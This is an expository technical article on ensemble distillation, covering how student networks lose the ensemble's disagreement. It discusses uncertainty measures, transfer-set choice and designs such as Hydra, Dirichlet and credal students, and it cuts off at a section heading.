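# Choosing distillation inputs so that students keep an ensemble's disagreement

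## Ensemble disagreement, distillation and the transfer set

Ensemble distillation compresses several neural networks into one. Engineers first train an ensemble, a set of networks called its members, for the same task, usually from different random starting weights, and average their predictions. They then train a single network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's outputs with much less computation. On an input unlike anything in the training data, the members tend to give different answers, and this disagreement is a reason to distrust their average. The student usually keeps most of the ensemble's accuracy but often loses the information about disagreement. How much it keeps depends partly on the inputs used for distillation, since inputs on which all the members agree give the student almost no disagreement to copy.

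### Deep ensembles

The standard recipe comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). They started several networks from random weights, trained each on the whole training set in its own random order, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They recommended five members by default. Older ensemble methods gave every member a different resample of the data, but this made results worse with neural networks because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the random starting weights already made the members vary enough. On ImageNet, a benchmark of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, while adding five more cut it only to 18.7%.

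They also showed letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits. The letters were out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they did not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Inputs that do come from it are called in-distribution. The ensemble became less confident on the letters as the number of members grew. Its members disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit, and agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Members can therefore agree on an OOD input if it resembles the training data.

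Networks with the same architecture, the same training data and nearly the same accuracy can still make different predictions, because a finite training set leaves many functions that fit it about equally well. Training brings the members' predictions closer together on the training examples, but away from those examples each network extrapolates in a way that depends on its starting weights. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared networks from different random starts with snapshots taken along a single training run. The snapshots made very similar predictions. The independent networks reached similar accuracy with almost orthogonal weight vectors, and differed on many more labels. A path through weight space can connect two such solutions while the loss stays low, but the predictions still change along the way.

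Independent networks disagreed more as the researchers corrupted the test images more heavily. They also disagreed strongly on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that is out of distribution for a network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. On SVHN, the divergence between predictions was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and 0.034 for networks drawn from a simple Gaussian distribution around one solution.

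These results are old, but a July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), still treats deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard. It adds two caveats: part of their advantage disappears once each member is well calibrated on its own, and some single-network methods now match them at OOD detection. An ensemble of five networks also needs five times the training, memory and computation of one. Distillation removes most of the memory and computation needed to run the ensemble, but all five members must still be trained.

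### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

An averaged prediction hides how the members arrived at it. The usual tool for recovering that information is entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes: $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Write $p_m$ for the prediction of member $m$ on some input and $\bar p$ for the average over all $M$ members. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, split the entropy of the average into two parts:

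$$H[\bar p] \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] \;+\; \mathrm{MI}$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected data uncertainty, which is the average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions. The remaining term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is the standard measure of disagreement. It is positive only if the members' predictions differ.

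If two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) over two classes, their average is (0.5, 0.5) and the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Each member's entropy is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$, so the expected data uncertainty is 0.325 and the disagreement is the remaining 0.368. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and the total uncertainty are unchanged, but the expected data uncertainty is also 0.693 and the disagreement is zero. The first pair of predictions is typical of an input that the training data did not prepare the ensemble for. The second is what one would hope to see on a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, where more training data would not help.

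Some papers instead measure disagreement by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between pairs of members. KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln(p_c/q_c)$, is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. For the split pair it is 1.758 in either direction. The formula in Gillis and Trappenberg's survey also includes each member's zero divergence from itself, which halves the average to 0.879, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

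The two measures also behave differently at the extremes. If the split pair becomes more confident, at (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), mutual information rises to 0.685 and can never pass 0.693, while the pairwise divergence rises to 6.9. A few near-zero probabilities can therefore dominate an average of pairwise KL. Mutual information has the opposite weakness. It stays small when members differ but are all unsure, a problem Gillis and Trappenberg trace through recent criticism. Members at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) pick different classes, but their mutual information is only 0.020.

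### Distillation and the transfer set

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which built on earlier compression work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Their student learns from the teacher's full set of class probabilities, called soft targets, instead of a single correct label. Soft targets can show, for example, that one handwritten 2 looks rather like a 3 and another more like a 7. A confident teacher gives these alternatives such tiny probabilities that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the probabilities by dividing the logits (the raw class scores) of both networks by a temperature $T$ above 1. After training, the student runs at $T=1$.

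Distillation preserves most of an ensemble's gain in accuracy. In a speech-recognition experiment, a single network classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly and an ensemble of ten reached 61.1%. A student the size of one member reached 60.8%.

The transfer set is the inputs on which engineers query the ensemble and train the student to match it. It needs no labels, because the ensemble supplies the targets. It can be the original training set, data from elsewhere, or altered versions of either. Hinton and colleagues found that the original training set works well, and most later work has used it too.

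"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment that shows how a gap in the transfer set affects a student. The researchers removed every 3 from the transfer set of a digit classifier, and the student then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because the student's bias for the class 3 was far too low. After the researchers raised that bias by 3.5, a value they chose for the best test performance, the student misclassified only 14 threes. The soft targets on other digits had taught the student what a 3 looks like, but not the right bias for that class.

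### Three kinds of student

What a student can say about disagreement depends first on its output and its loss. In mean distillation the student produces one prediction $q$ and learns to match the ensemble's average:

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The expectation is taken over the transfer set. The target is (0.5, 0.5) for both the split pair and the undecided pair, so even a perfect student makes the same prediction for both. The entropy of that prediction is the total uncertainty, which an OOD detector can use, but disagreement can't be recovered from it. *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) compares students by disagreement and therefore lists "N/A" for the mean student.

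Distribution distillation changes the output. The student of Malinin and colleagues predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class. The ratios between the parameters set the average prediction, and their sum $\alpha_0$ sets how tightly the predictions cluster around it. With two classes, parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both have the mean (0.5, 0.5), but the first implies a mutual information of 0.193 nats and the second only 0.005. The student can thus report disagreement from a single evaluation. Training maximises the likelihood of the members' individual predictions, and the loss for one input is

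$$L_{\text{Dir}} = -\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) + \sum_c \ln\Gamma(\alpha_c) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_c (\alpha_c - 1)\ln p_{m,c}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. This loss is hard to optimise from a cold start. On training data the members are usually almost certain, so their predictions sit in a corner of the space of possible probability vectors, while an untrained student places its Dirichlet near the centre, with little mass in the corners. The two distributions barely overlap. Malinin and colleagues therefore soften both with a temperature, which moves them towards each other, and lower it to 1 as training goes on. Softening also shrinks the differences between members, so the return to 1 is what puts the original disagreement back into the targets.

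One-to-one distillation gives the student as many outputs as the ensemble has members and pairs them off. Output $q_m$ copies member $m$:

$$L_{\text{1-1}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, q_m)\Big]$$

Compared with mean distillation, the average is now outside the divergence, but this changes the result only because the student has separate outputs. If all the outputs were the same $q$, the bracket would equal $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$ plus the ensemble's mutual information, which the student cannot change, so training would again produce the mean student. With separate outputs, the student's disagreement can be computed with the same formula as the ensemble's. Researchers often add an ordinary loss on the true labels; *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) gives it a weight of 0.1 and the distillation loss a weight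 of 0.9.

The separate outputs can come from small heads on a shared network, as in Hydra, or from subnetworks. Nam and colleagues used BatchEnsemble, in which all subnetworks share one weight matrix $W$ per layer. Subnetwork $j$ rescales it with two short vectors of its own, $W_j = W \circ r_j s_j^{\top}$, where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while four BatchEnsemble subnetworks need 266,240.

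Separate outputs allow disagreement but don't guarantee it. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10 from scratch, without distillation, and found its subnetworks almost identical. On SVHN, the subnetworks' divergence was 0.010, against 0.277 for a deep ensemble. The networks were fairly small and training was short, and the researchers attribute the better results reported by BatchEnsemble's inventors largely to scale. Still, a distilled BatchEnsemble student has to learn its disagreement from the targets, because the architecture itself produces hardly any.

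### Measuring success

OOD detection, unlike calibration, tests how well an uncertainty score separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. Researchers score a mix of in-distribution and OOD images and usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score can be total entropy or disagreement, and the choice matters because entropy is also high for ambiguous but familiar inputs.

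Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should get 80 of them right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_b$ by confidence and averages the gap:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

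A lower ECE is better, but a classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. On ten equally common classes, one that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.1 has an ECE of zero. Papers therefore also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\ln$ of the probability given to the correct label. NLL is low when a classifier is both accurate and well calibrated, and confident errors raise it sharply. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.105, while a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

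Both measures need correct labels, so they apply under dataset shift, where the inputs change but the labels remain valid, but not to a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The common benchmarks for dataset shift are CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which are corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. Nam and colleagues used 15 types of corruption at five strengths each, while Fort and colleagues counted 19 types for CIFAR-10-C, so averages over "all corruptions" can differ slightly between papers.

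The results of Zamyatin and colleagues illustrate the usual range. The corrupted images use the highest corruption strength. Monte Carlo dropout, included for comparison, substitutes for an ensemble and takes less compute. It evaluates one network several times with randomly chosen units switched off.

| Model | NLL, clean | ECE, clean | NLL, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
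| Single network | 0.237 | 0.034 | 2.545 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.210 | 0.021 | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.152 | 0.007 | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.230 | 0.032 | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.888 |

The deep ensemble is best in every column, but on heavily corrupted images its confidence is still off by about 20 percentage points on average, and a student that copied it perfectly would have the same error.

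Much miscalibration is easy to repair, which further complicates comparisons of calibration. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a calibration method, divides a trained network's logits by one number, chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. It uses the same formula that softens distillation targets, but it is applied after training to improve calibration. It doesn't change the most probable class, so accuracy stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends it partly because differences in overall confidence can hide other differences between models.

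Temperature scaling can greatly change a comparison of calibration. On CIFAR-100, Nam and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.094 for an undistilled BatchEnsemble and 0.035 for a deep ensemble. After temperature scaling, the figures were 0.027 and 0.022, which removed most of the gap. An improvement in ECE before scaling may therefore be no greater than what adjusting a single temperature would achieve. Temperature scaling is less reliable under dataset shift, because the temperature is chosen using clean images, and a network calibrated on those can still be confidently wrong on corrupted ones.

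A student can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a student that outputs a tenth of the ensemble's disagreement on every input has the same AUROC as the ensemble, even though every value is wrong. Calibration depends only on the values of the averaged prediction. A mean student that predicts (0.5, 0.5) for the split pair is as well calibrated there as the ensemble, but it shows no disagreement. In the table, Monte Carlo dropout cut the ECE on corrupted images from 0.323 to 0.251 but was no better than a single network at recognising house numbers as foreign.

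## Why a student trained on familiar inputs loses the disagreement

A student can match the ensemble on every input in the transfer set and still predict too little disagreement on other inputs. This is easiest to see when inputs have only two dimensions, because a map can then show the uncertainty at every point.

### The three-spiral experiment

Malinin and colleagues generated data along three spiral arms, one per class, that wind outwards from a common centre. The noise grows along the arms, so the classes overlap in places and even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. They trained 100 small networks from different random starts on 3,000 points, 1,000 per arm, then distilled all 100 into one network with a Dirichlet output, using the same 3,000 points as the transfer set.

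The student kept most of the ensemble's accuracy. The individual networks misclassified 13.21% of test points on average, the ensemble 12.37% and the student 12.47%. Near the spirals, the student also correctly predicted high data uncertainty where the arms overlap, and kept this separate from disagreement. But in some patches far from any training point, it predicted little disagreement. An OOD detector that relied on this student would accept a point in one of those patches as familiar.

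Such holes may arise from the way the student computes its outputs. Each Dirichlet parameter is the exponential of a logit, $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$. If both logits of a two-class student rise from 0 to 3.9, its parameters go from (1, 1), as in the earlier example, to about (50, 50), which represents almost no disagreement. Far from the spirals, there are no training points to keep the logits low, so they may grow this much in some directions and not in others. Malinin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

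To test a remedy, researchers sampled points from a thick ring well outside the spiral-shaped training data, recorded the ensemble's predictions there, and added the points to the transfer set. The new student's predictions showed high disagreement far from the data, as the ensemble's do. Its error rose only from 12.47% to 12.50%, about one more mistake on 3,000 test points.

The evidence for the repair is a set of maps, with no measurement of how much of the plane the holes covered. The ring also surrounded the data on every side, which is easy in a plane but hard to reproduce elsewhere, and no collection of photographs surrounds CIFAR-10 in that way.

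A transfer set made of training inputs can fail in two ways. The ensemble's members may agree on those inputs, so the targets contain hardly any disagreement, or the set may leave out the region where the student will later have to report disagreement. The spiral example mainly illustrates the second failure, because the student did well wherever it had data. Malinin and colleagues add that an ensemble is usually less diverse on its own training data than on held-out data, which makes the problem worse. For image classifiers that fit their training sets almost perfectly, this agreement is a serious problem by itself.

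### Members agree on the images they trained on

Training pushes every member's probability for the correct label towards 1 on the training images. If there are ten classes and every member gives the correct one a probability of at least 0.999, their average does too, so its entropy is at most 0.010 nats. The mutual information can't exceed that entropy, so it is also at most 0.010 nats, however differently the members behave on other images.

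Even a one-to-one student gains little from learning the disagreement in such targets. The mutual information equals the difference in loss between a student whose outputs all match the ensemble's average and one whose outputs copy their members perfectly, so learning all of the disagreement lowers the loss here by at most 0.010 nats.

Nam and colleagues looked for this agreement in CIFAR-10 classifiers. They plotted the class probabilities that eight networks gave to randomly chosen training images, and the eight sets of predictions were nearly identical. They also found that the average pairwise KL divergence within a four-member ensemble was much smaller on training images than on test images, even though both sets of images came from the same source.

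A BatchEnsemble student distilled on unaltered training images showed very little disagreement on test images, as did one trained from scratch without an ensemble. The distilled student's subnetworks learned to agree because the ensemble members they copied made almost the same predictions on the training images. Nam and colleagues got more disagreement from the same ensemble by perturbing the images.

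In *Functional Ensemble Distillation*, Penso, Achituve and Fetaya (2022) measured how often two members of an ensemble choose different labels for training images and for test images. The ensemble had 120 networks, drawn with a sampling method that approximates Bayesian inference. On CIFAR-100, two members chose different labels for 2.5% of training images and 28.0% of test images. On STL-10, which has only 500 labelled images per class, the figures were 1.8% and 12.2%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 8% and 14%.

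How severe the problem is therefore depends on the dataset and ensemble. Penso and colleagues note that their sampling method gives slightly more diversity on training images than ordinary training from different random starts, so the gap for a standard deep ensemble may be wider. Their measure also ignores differences in probabilities that leave the top label unchanged.

Raising the temperature can enlarge the differences between members' predictions on the same inputs. Suppose two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 in a two-class problem. At temperature 1, their predictions differ by 0.0009. At temperature 4, the probabilities become 0.849 and 0.909, a difference of 0.06 that the student can learn from. This recovers differences in confidence between members that choose the same class, but it can't show which classes they would choose on an image where they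 disagree about the class.

Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, measured the effect of temperature on students trained to identify 102 web services from encrypted internet traffic. He distilled a five-network ensemble into a student 112 times smaller, and an equally accurate single network into an identical student, then checked whether each student's scores for how unfamiliar a connection looked followed those of its own teacher. At temperature 1 they did not. The teachers were about 96% accurate, and their targets were so close to plain labels that the student behaved like one trained without a teacher. At temperature 4 both students shifted slightly towards their own teachers, but lost about 1.6 percentage points of macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally.

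The higher temperature helped the student detect unknown services when the detection score was computed from the network's internal features. With that score, the student distilled at temperature 4 did better than the one distilled at temperature 1, and recovered essentially all of the ensemble's advantage over a small network trained directly. It did worse when the score was computed from the logits, with an AUROC of 0.809 against 0.834 for the student distilled at temperature 1.

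A student trained by distribution distillation showed the same split, ranking as the worst detector by the logit score and among the best by the feature scores. A poor result on one score is therefore weak evidence that the student has lost all the information. The gain on the feature scores is also not clear evidence that the student inherited the information from its teacher, because training on slightly softened labels without a teacher did even better.

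### No constraint where the transfer set has no inputs

An ensemble's strong disagreement on unfamiliar inputs doesn't help the student if nobody queries the ensemble on those inputs. Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015) noted in *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* that the choice of inputs determines where the student's predictions will be accurate. In their example, an ordinary network trained to classify 20 points in a plane was highly confident even in regions far from all of them. They distilled about 1,000 sampled networks into a student, using points drawn at random from the whole square between −10 and 10 on each axis.

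Across a grid of points, the ordinary network's average KL divergence from a reference calculation that took much more computation was 0.246. The sampled networks together reached 0.007, and the best student reached 0.009 with 140 parameters. Mean distillation taught the student where to be unsure, but not how much the networks disagreed. The student was still accurate far from the data because the transfer set included points there.

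Using a grid of inputs does not work for images because the grid would be too large. With ten values per axis, a grid has 100 points in the plane and $10^{784}$ points for handwritten digits of 784 pixels. Korattikara and colleagues instead added slight noise to the training images of digits, which keeps the transfer set very close to the training data.

A simple bound shows what covering a region achieves. Let $d(x)$ be the divergence between the ensemble's and the student's predictions on input $x$, and let auxiliary inputs make up a share $\lambda$ of the transfer set. Write $\bar d$ for the average divergence over the whole transfer set, $\bar d_{\text{in}}$ for the average over the original inputs and $\bar d_{\text{aux}}$ for the average over the auxiliary ones. Then

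$$\bar d = (1-\lambda)\,\bar d_{\text{in}} + \lambda\,\bar d_{\text{aux}} \;\ge\; \lambda\,\bar d_{\text{aux}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar d_{\text{aux}} \le \frac{\bar d}{\lambda}.$$

Because a divergence is never negative, its average over the whole transfer set limits its average on any part of the set. If auxiliary inputs make up 20% of the transfer set and the average divergence over the whole set is 0.02, the average on the auxiliary inputs is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if the student matches the ensemble exactly on all the original inputs.

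A KL divergence of 0.1 still allows a class probability to be off by up to 22 percentage points, by Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two distributions can differ for a given KL divergence. The bound on the auxiliary average soon becomes useless as the auxiliary share shrinks. At a share of 0.01, the same overall average guarantees only that the auxiliary average is at most 2.

The bound's guarantee also depends on the loss. For a mean student, $d$ compares only average predictions, so a small value doesn't show that the student keeps the ensemble's disagreement. For a one-to-one student, $d$ compares each output with its own member, so a small value means that the student's disagreement is close to the ensemble's. The Dirichlet loss can be negative, so the argument applies instead to how far the loss exceeds its lowest possible value on each input. A student that reached that value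 would have the best-fitting Dirichlet, which may not match the shape of the distribution of the members' predictions.

For inputs that the transfer set never covers, $\lambda$ is zero and there is no bound. Two students can have the same loss even if one outputs strong disagreement in the uncovered region and the other outputs none. Their outputs there depend on the architecture, the random initialisation and the optimiser, not on the ensemble.

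New inputs fall between these cases. Suppose they come from a distribution in which no kind of input is more than $c$ times as common as it is among the auxiliary inputs. If the student does as well on fresh auxiliary inputs as on those in the transfer set, its average divergence on the new inputs is at most $c\,\bar d/\lambda$. With $c=3$, the bound in the earlier example is 0.3. If the new distribution includes inputs that never occur among the auxiliary ones, no finite $c$ exists, so the bound does not apply. The student may still generalise well to such inputs, but this has to be tested.

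The bound also assumes that training makes $\bar d$ small, but it often doesn't. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, 2021) distilled CIFAR-100 classifiers into students with the same architecture, which could in principle have copied their teachers exactly. When they added 50,000 synthetic images, the student chose the teacher's label on only 95% of its own transfer set. When they used a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, it did so on about 60%.

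Longer training helped only a little. In a smaller experiment, going from 300 epochs to 5,000 raised the student's match with the teacher from 79% to 83%. The match reached nearly 100% when the student's weights started more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's, so a good solution existed that ordinary training from a random start did not find.

Adding auxiliary inputs can therefore raise $\lambda$ and $\bar d$ together, and if both double, the bound does not improve. The ring barely hurt the spiral student, but Stanton and colleagues found that adding noise images or OOD images made students worse on every measure on ordinary test images.

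### Whether fresh in-distribution inputs would be enough

If members agree on training images because they trained on them, an obvious remedy is to distil on held-out images from the same distribution. Penso and colleagues tried this without collecting new data. They split the training images into ten parts and trained 12 networks on each combination of nine parts. For each image, they distilled only from the 12 networks that had not trained on it. In two other versions, each network or group of networks trained on a random resample, and the images left out served as its held-out images.

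The student takes random noise as an extra input, so each draw gives a different prediction and stands in for one ensemble member. The table shows how often two members, or two draws from the student, predicted the same label on CIFAR-100.

| Predictions used for distillation | Members, transfer set | Members, test set | Student, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| On images the members trained on | 97.5% | 72.0% | 97.6% |
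| On unseen images, ten parts | 79.0% | 72.8% | 80.4% |
| On unseen images, 10 resamples | 69.3% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| On unseen images, 120 resamples | 69.1% | 67.7% | 69.1% |

In each row, the student agrees with itself on test images about as often as the members agreed on the transfer set. The student distilled on the members' own training images agreed with itself on test images almost exactly as often as the members had agreed on their training images, and far more often than the members agreed on the test images. Distilling on unseen images removed most of that excess. The match is looser on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the student distilled on the members' training images agreed with itself 99.2% of the time, although the members had agreed on only 91.9% of those training images.

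Even when distilled on unseen images, the student was less accurate than the ensemble. All four CIFAR-100 students classified between 67% and 69% of test images correctly, six to ten percentage points below their ensembles. Stanton and colleagues likewise found that, compared with a student distilled on the ensemble's own training images, one distilled on unseen CIFAR-100 images matched its ensemble better on test images and was better calibrated, but was less accurate. Their best students chose the ensemble's label only about 85% of the time.

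In one study, researchers concluded that the choice of transfer set was not the main reason students fail to match their teachers. But their test images came from the same distribution as the transfer set, so the experiment could not show how well students match their teachers in a region that the transfer set leaves out.

*Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (2020) supports the more general point that extra inputs help. It adds artificial examples to a tabular transfer set, which brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's. This benefit, too, is greatest where the extra examples resemble the inputs the student will receive.

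Fresh in-distribution inputs can thus restore disagreement on ordinary test images, but they leave $\lambda$ at zero outside the distribution. Another 3,000 points from the spirals would fall on or near the spirals, and the region where Malinin and colleagues found the holes would stay empty.

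## Students built to keep disagreement without new inputs

Some researchers keep the transfer set unchanged and redesign the student. A suitable output format lets the student represent the ensemble's disagreement, but it is less clear how much any format can help on ordinary training images, because their targets contain so little disagreement.

### Hydra: one head per member

In Hydra, the early layers of the student form a shared body, which processes each input once. Each ensemble member has its own small head, which turns the body's features into class probabilities. For CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues distilled an ensemble of 50 networks with the same small convolutional architecture. They used that architecture without its last block as the body, and gave each head its own block.

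Tran and colleagues trained the student in two phases, both using the ensemble's training data. They first trained the body and a single head to match the ensemble's average prediction. They then copied that head 49 times and trained each of the 50 heads to match one ensemble member. Without the first phase, training sometimes failed to converge.

All the heads are identical when the second phase begins, so the student's disagreement is zero. Only differences between the members' predictions on the transfer set can make the heads diverge, and those differences are small on images that every member fits almost perfectly.

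Tran and colleagues compared the student's mutual information with the ensemble's on each input and averaged the absolute difference. The table gives this gap (lower is better) for Hydra and for a student with a Dirichlet output, with the reported standard deviation over three runs.

| Test inputs | Hydra | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, rotated | 0.053 ± 0.012 | 0.294 ± 0.011 |
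| MNIST digits, moved sideways | 0.155 ± 0.028 | 0.194 ± 0.008 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.272 ± 0.086 | 0.164 ± 0.167 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.098 ± 0.074 | 0.088 ± 0.137 |
| CIFAR-10, translated | 0.165 ± 0.033 | 0.133 ± 0.032 |
| SVHN | 0.361 ± 0.119 | 0.392 ± 0.121 |

Hydra has a large advantage only on rotated digits. On SVHN, the two students differ by 0.03, which is a quarter of either student's standard deviation. On Fashion-MNIST, the Dirichlet student's standard deviation is larger than its average gap.

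Hydra kept little of the ensemble's disagreement on the CIFAR-10 test images. The ensemble's mutual information averaged 0.1055, so a student with no disagreement would have a gap of 0.1055. Hydra's gap was 0.098. Its mutual information averaged 0.0074, about 7% of the ensemble's, while the Dirichlet student's averaged 0.0280, or 27%. Hydra's separate heads still improved the average prediction, giving it the best NLL of the students at 0.318, compared with 0.360 for a mean student and 0.439 for the Dirichlet student.

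The comparison is unreliable, partly because Hydra had 3.95 million weights on CIFAR-10 and the Dirichlet student had 0.27 million. Some of the reported values also contradict each other. The Dirichlet student's gap on ordinary MNIST test digits is reported as 0.000026, but its average mutual information there is 0.116 and the ensemble's is 0.00001, which would make the gap at least 0.116. If the mutual information figures are right, the student's disagreement was far too high on familiar digits, which may also explain its large gap on rotated ones. The standard deviations are doubtful too. Given Hydra's average mutual information on CIFAR-10, its gap must lie between 0.098 and 0.113, so the standard deviation between runs can't be 0.074. That figure may instead describe variation between images.

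In *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022) trained all the heads of a later version of Hydra together from the start. They found that matching the ensemble's members did not make the heads differ, and added a penalty on the similarity between each head's weights and the average of all the heads' weights. In their toy problems, most of the student's disagreement came from this penalty. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the ECE from 0.048 to 0.037 without extra data, below the 20-member ensemble's 0.046.

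But the penalty depends only on the weights, so it pushes the heads apart whether or not the ensemble's members disagree. Ferianc and Rodrigues tuned its strength by hand. They judged the result by comparing histograms of uncertainty over the whole test set, but a student can match the ensemble's histogram even if its heads disagree strongly on the wrong images.

### Credal distillation: an interval for each class

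Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, replaced the heads with intervals. For each class $c$, they took the lowest and highest probability that any member gives it, $l_c$ and $u_c$. All the probability vectors that fit inside these intervals form a credal set, and a wide set means that the members disagree. To classify an image they needed a single prediction from the set, which they placed the same fraction $\beta$ of the way up every interval:

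$$p^*_c = l_c + \beta\,(u_c - l_c), \qquad \beta = \frac{1-\sum_c l_c}{\sum_c (u_c-l_c)}$$

This choice of $\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The student outputs $p^*$, the width of each interval and $\beta$, a total of 21 numbers for ten classes. Its loss is the cross-entropy on $p^*$ plus the squared errors in the widths and in $\beta$. At test time, an optimiser finds the highest and lowest entropy of any prediction in the set, and the difference between them is the measure of disagreement.

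For the earlier pair of members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), both intervals run from 0.1 to 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $p^*$ is (0.5, 0.5). The highest entropy in the set is 0.693 and the lowest is 0.325, so the difference is 0.368, the same as the mutual information. The two measures differ when most members agree. If four members predict (0.9, 0.1) and one predicts (0.1, 0.9), mutual information falls to 0.248, but the entropy difference stays at 0.368 because one dissenting member is enough to keep the intervals and $p^*$ the same.

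Wang and colleagues distilled on the CIFAR-10 training images with standard augmentation and no auxiliary data. They trained 15 networks, formed 15 different ensembles of five from these, and distilled a student of each type from every ensemble. The table shows the AUROC for telling SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images with three network architectures. The ResNet50 networks started from pretrained weights.

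| Model and uncertainty score | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.900 | 0.876 | 0.895 |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 0.915 | 0.888 | 0.949 |
| Mean student, entropy | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.940 |
| Dirichlet student, mutual information | 0.909 | 0.878 | 0.868 |
| Credal student, entropy difference | 0.936 | 0.887 | 0.967 |

With VGG16 and ResNet50, the credal student detected house numbers better than the ensemble that taught it. Copying the ensemble's disagreement can't explain all of this, since a perfect copy under the same score would only equal the ensemble. The scores differ, however: Wang and colleagues used intervals for the student and mutual information or entropy for the ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which they also treated as OOD, the VGG16 credal student's AUROC was 0.965. The ensemble's was 0.932 with mutual information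 and 0.965 with entropy, so the student's advantage depends entirely on which ensemble score one picks. (Both values are surprisingly high for an average that includes the mildest corruptions, which barely alter an image.)

Wang and colleagues also softened the members' predictions with a temperature of 2.5 before measuring the intervals. For the earlier pair of members that give the correct class 0.999 and 0.9999, softening widens the interval from 0.0009 to 0.035. The student learns the softened width and keeps it at test time, so its intervals are wider than those from the ensemble's ordinary predictions. Detection was worse at a temperature of 1.

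As the ensemble grew from 5 members to 30, its OOD detection continued to improve, but the credal student's showed no consistent trend. If the student had kept the ensemble's disagreement, its detection should have improved somewhat too.

The intervals did little to improve calibration. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with VGG16, the credal student's ECE was 0.067, compared with 0.069 for the mean student, 0.064 for a single network trained without distillation and 0.015 for the ensemble. These values describe only $p^*$, and Wang and colleagues did not measure ECE on corrupted images.

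The researchers did test one natural dataset shift, on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images that pathologists labelled for tumours. They trained the ensemble and student on slides from one make of scanner and tested them on slides from two others. They discarded the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest as they discarded more. The area under the resulting curve was 0.971 for the student and 0.959 or 0.966 for the ensemble, depending on which uncertainty score they used. They didn't compare against a mean student, so we can't tell whether the intervals or distillation itself produced the gain.

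### The deep latent factor model

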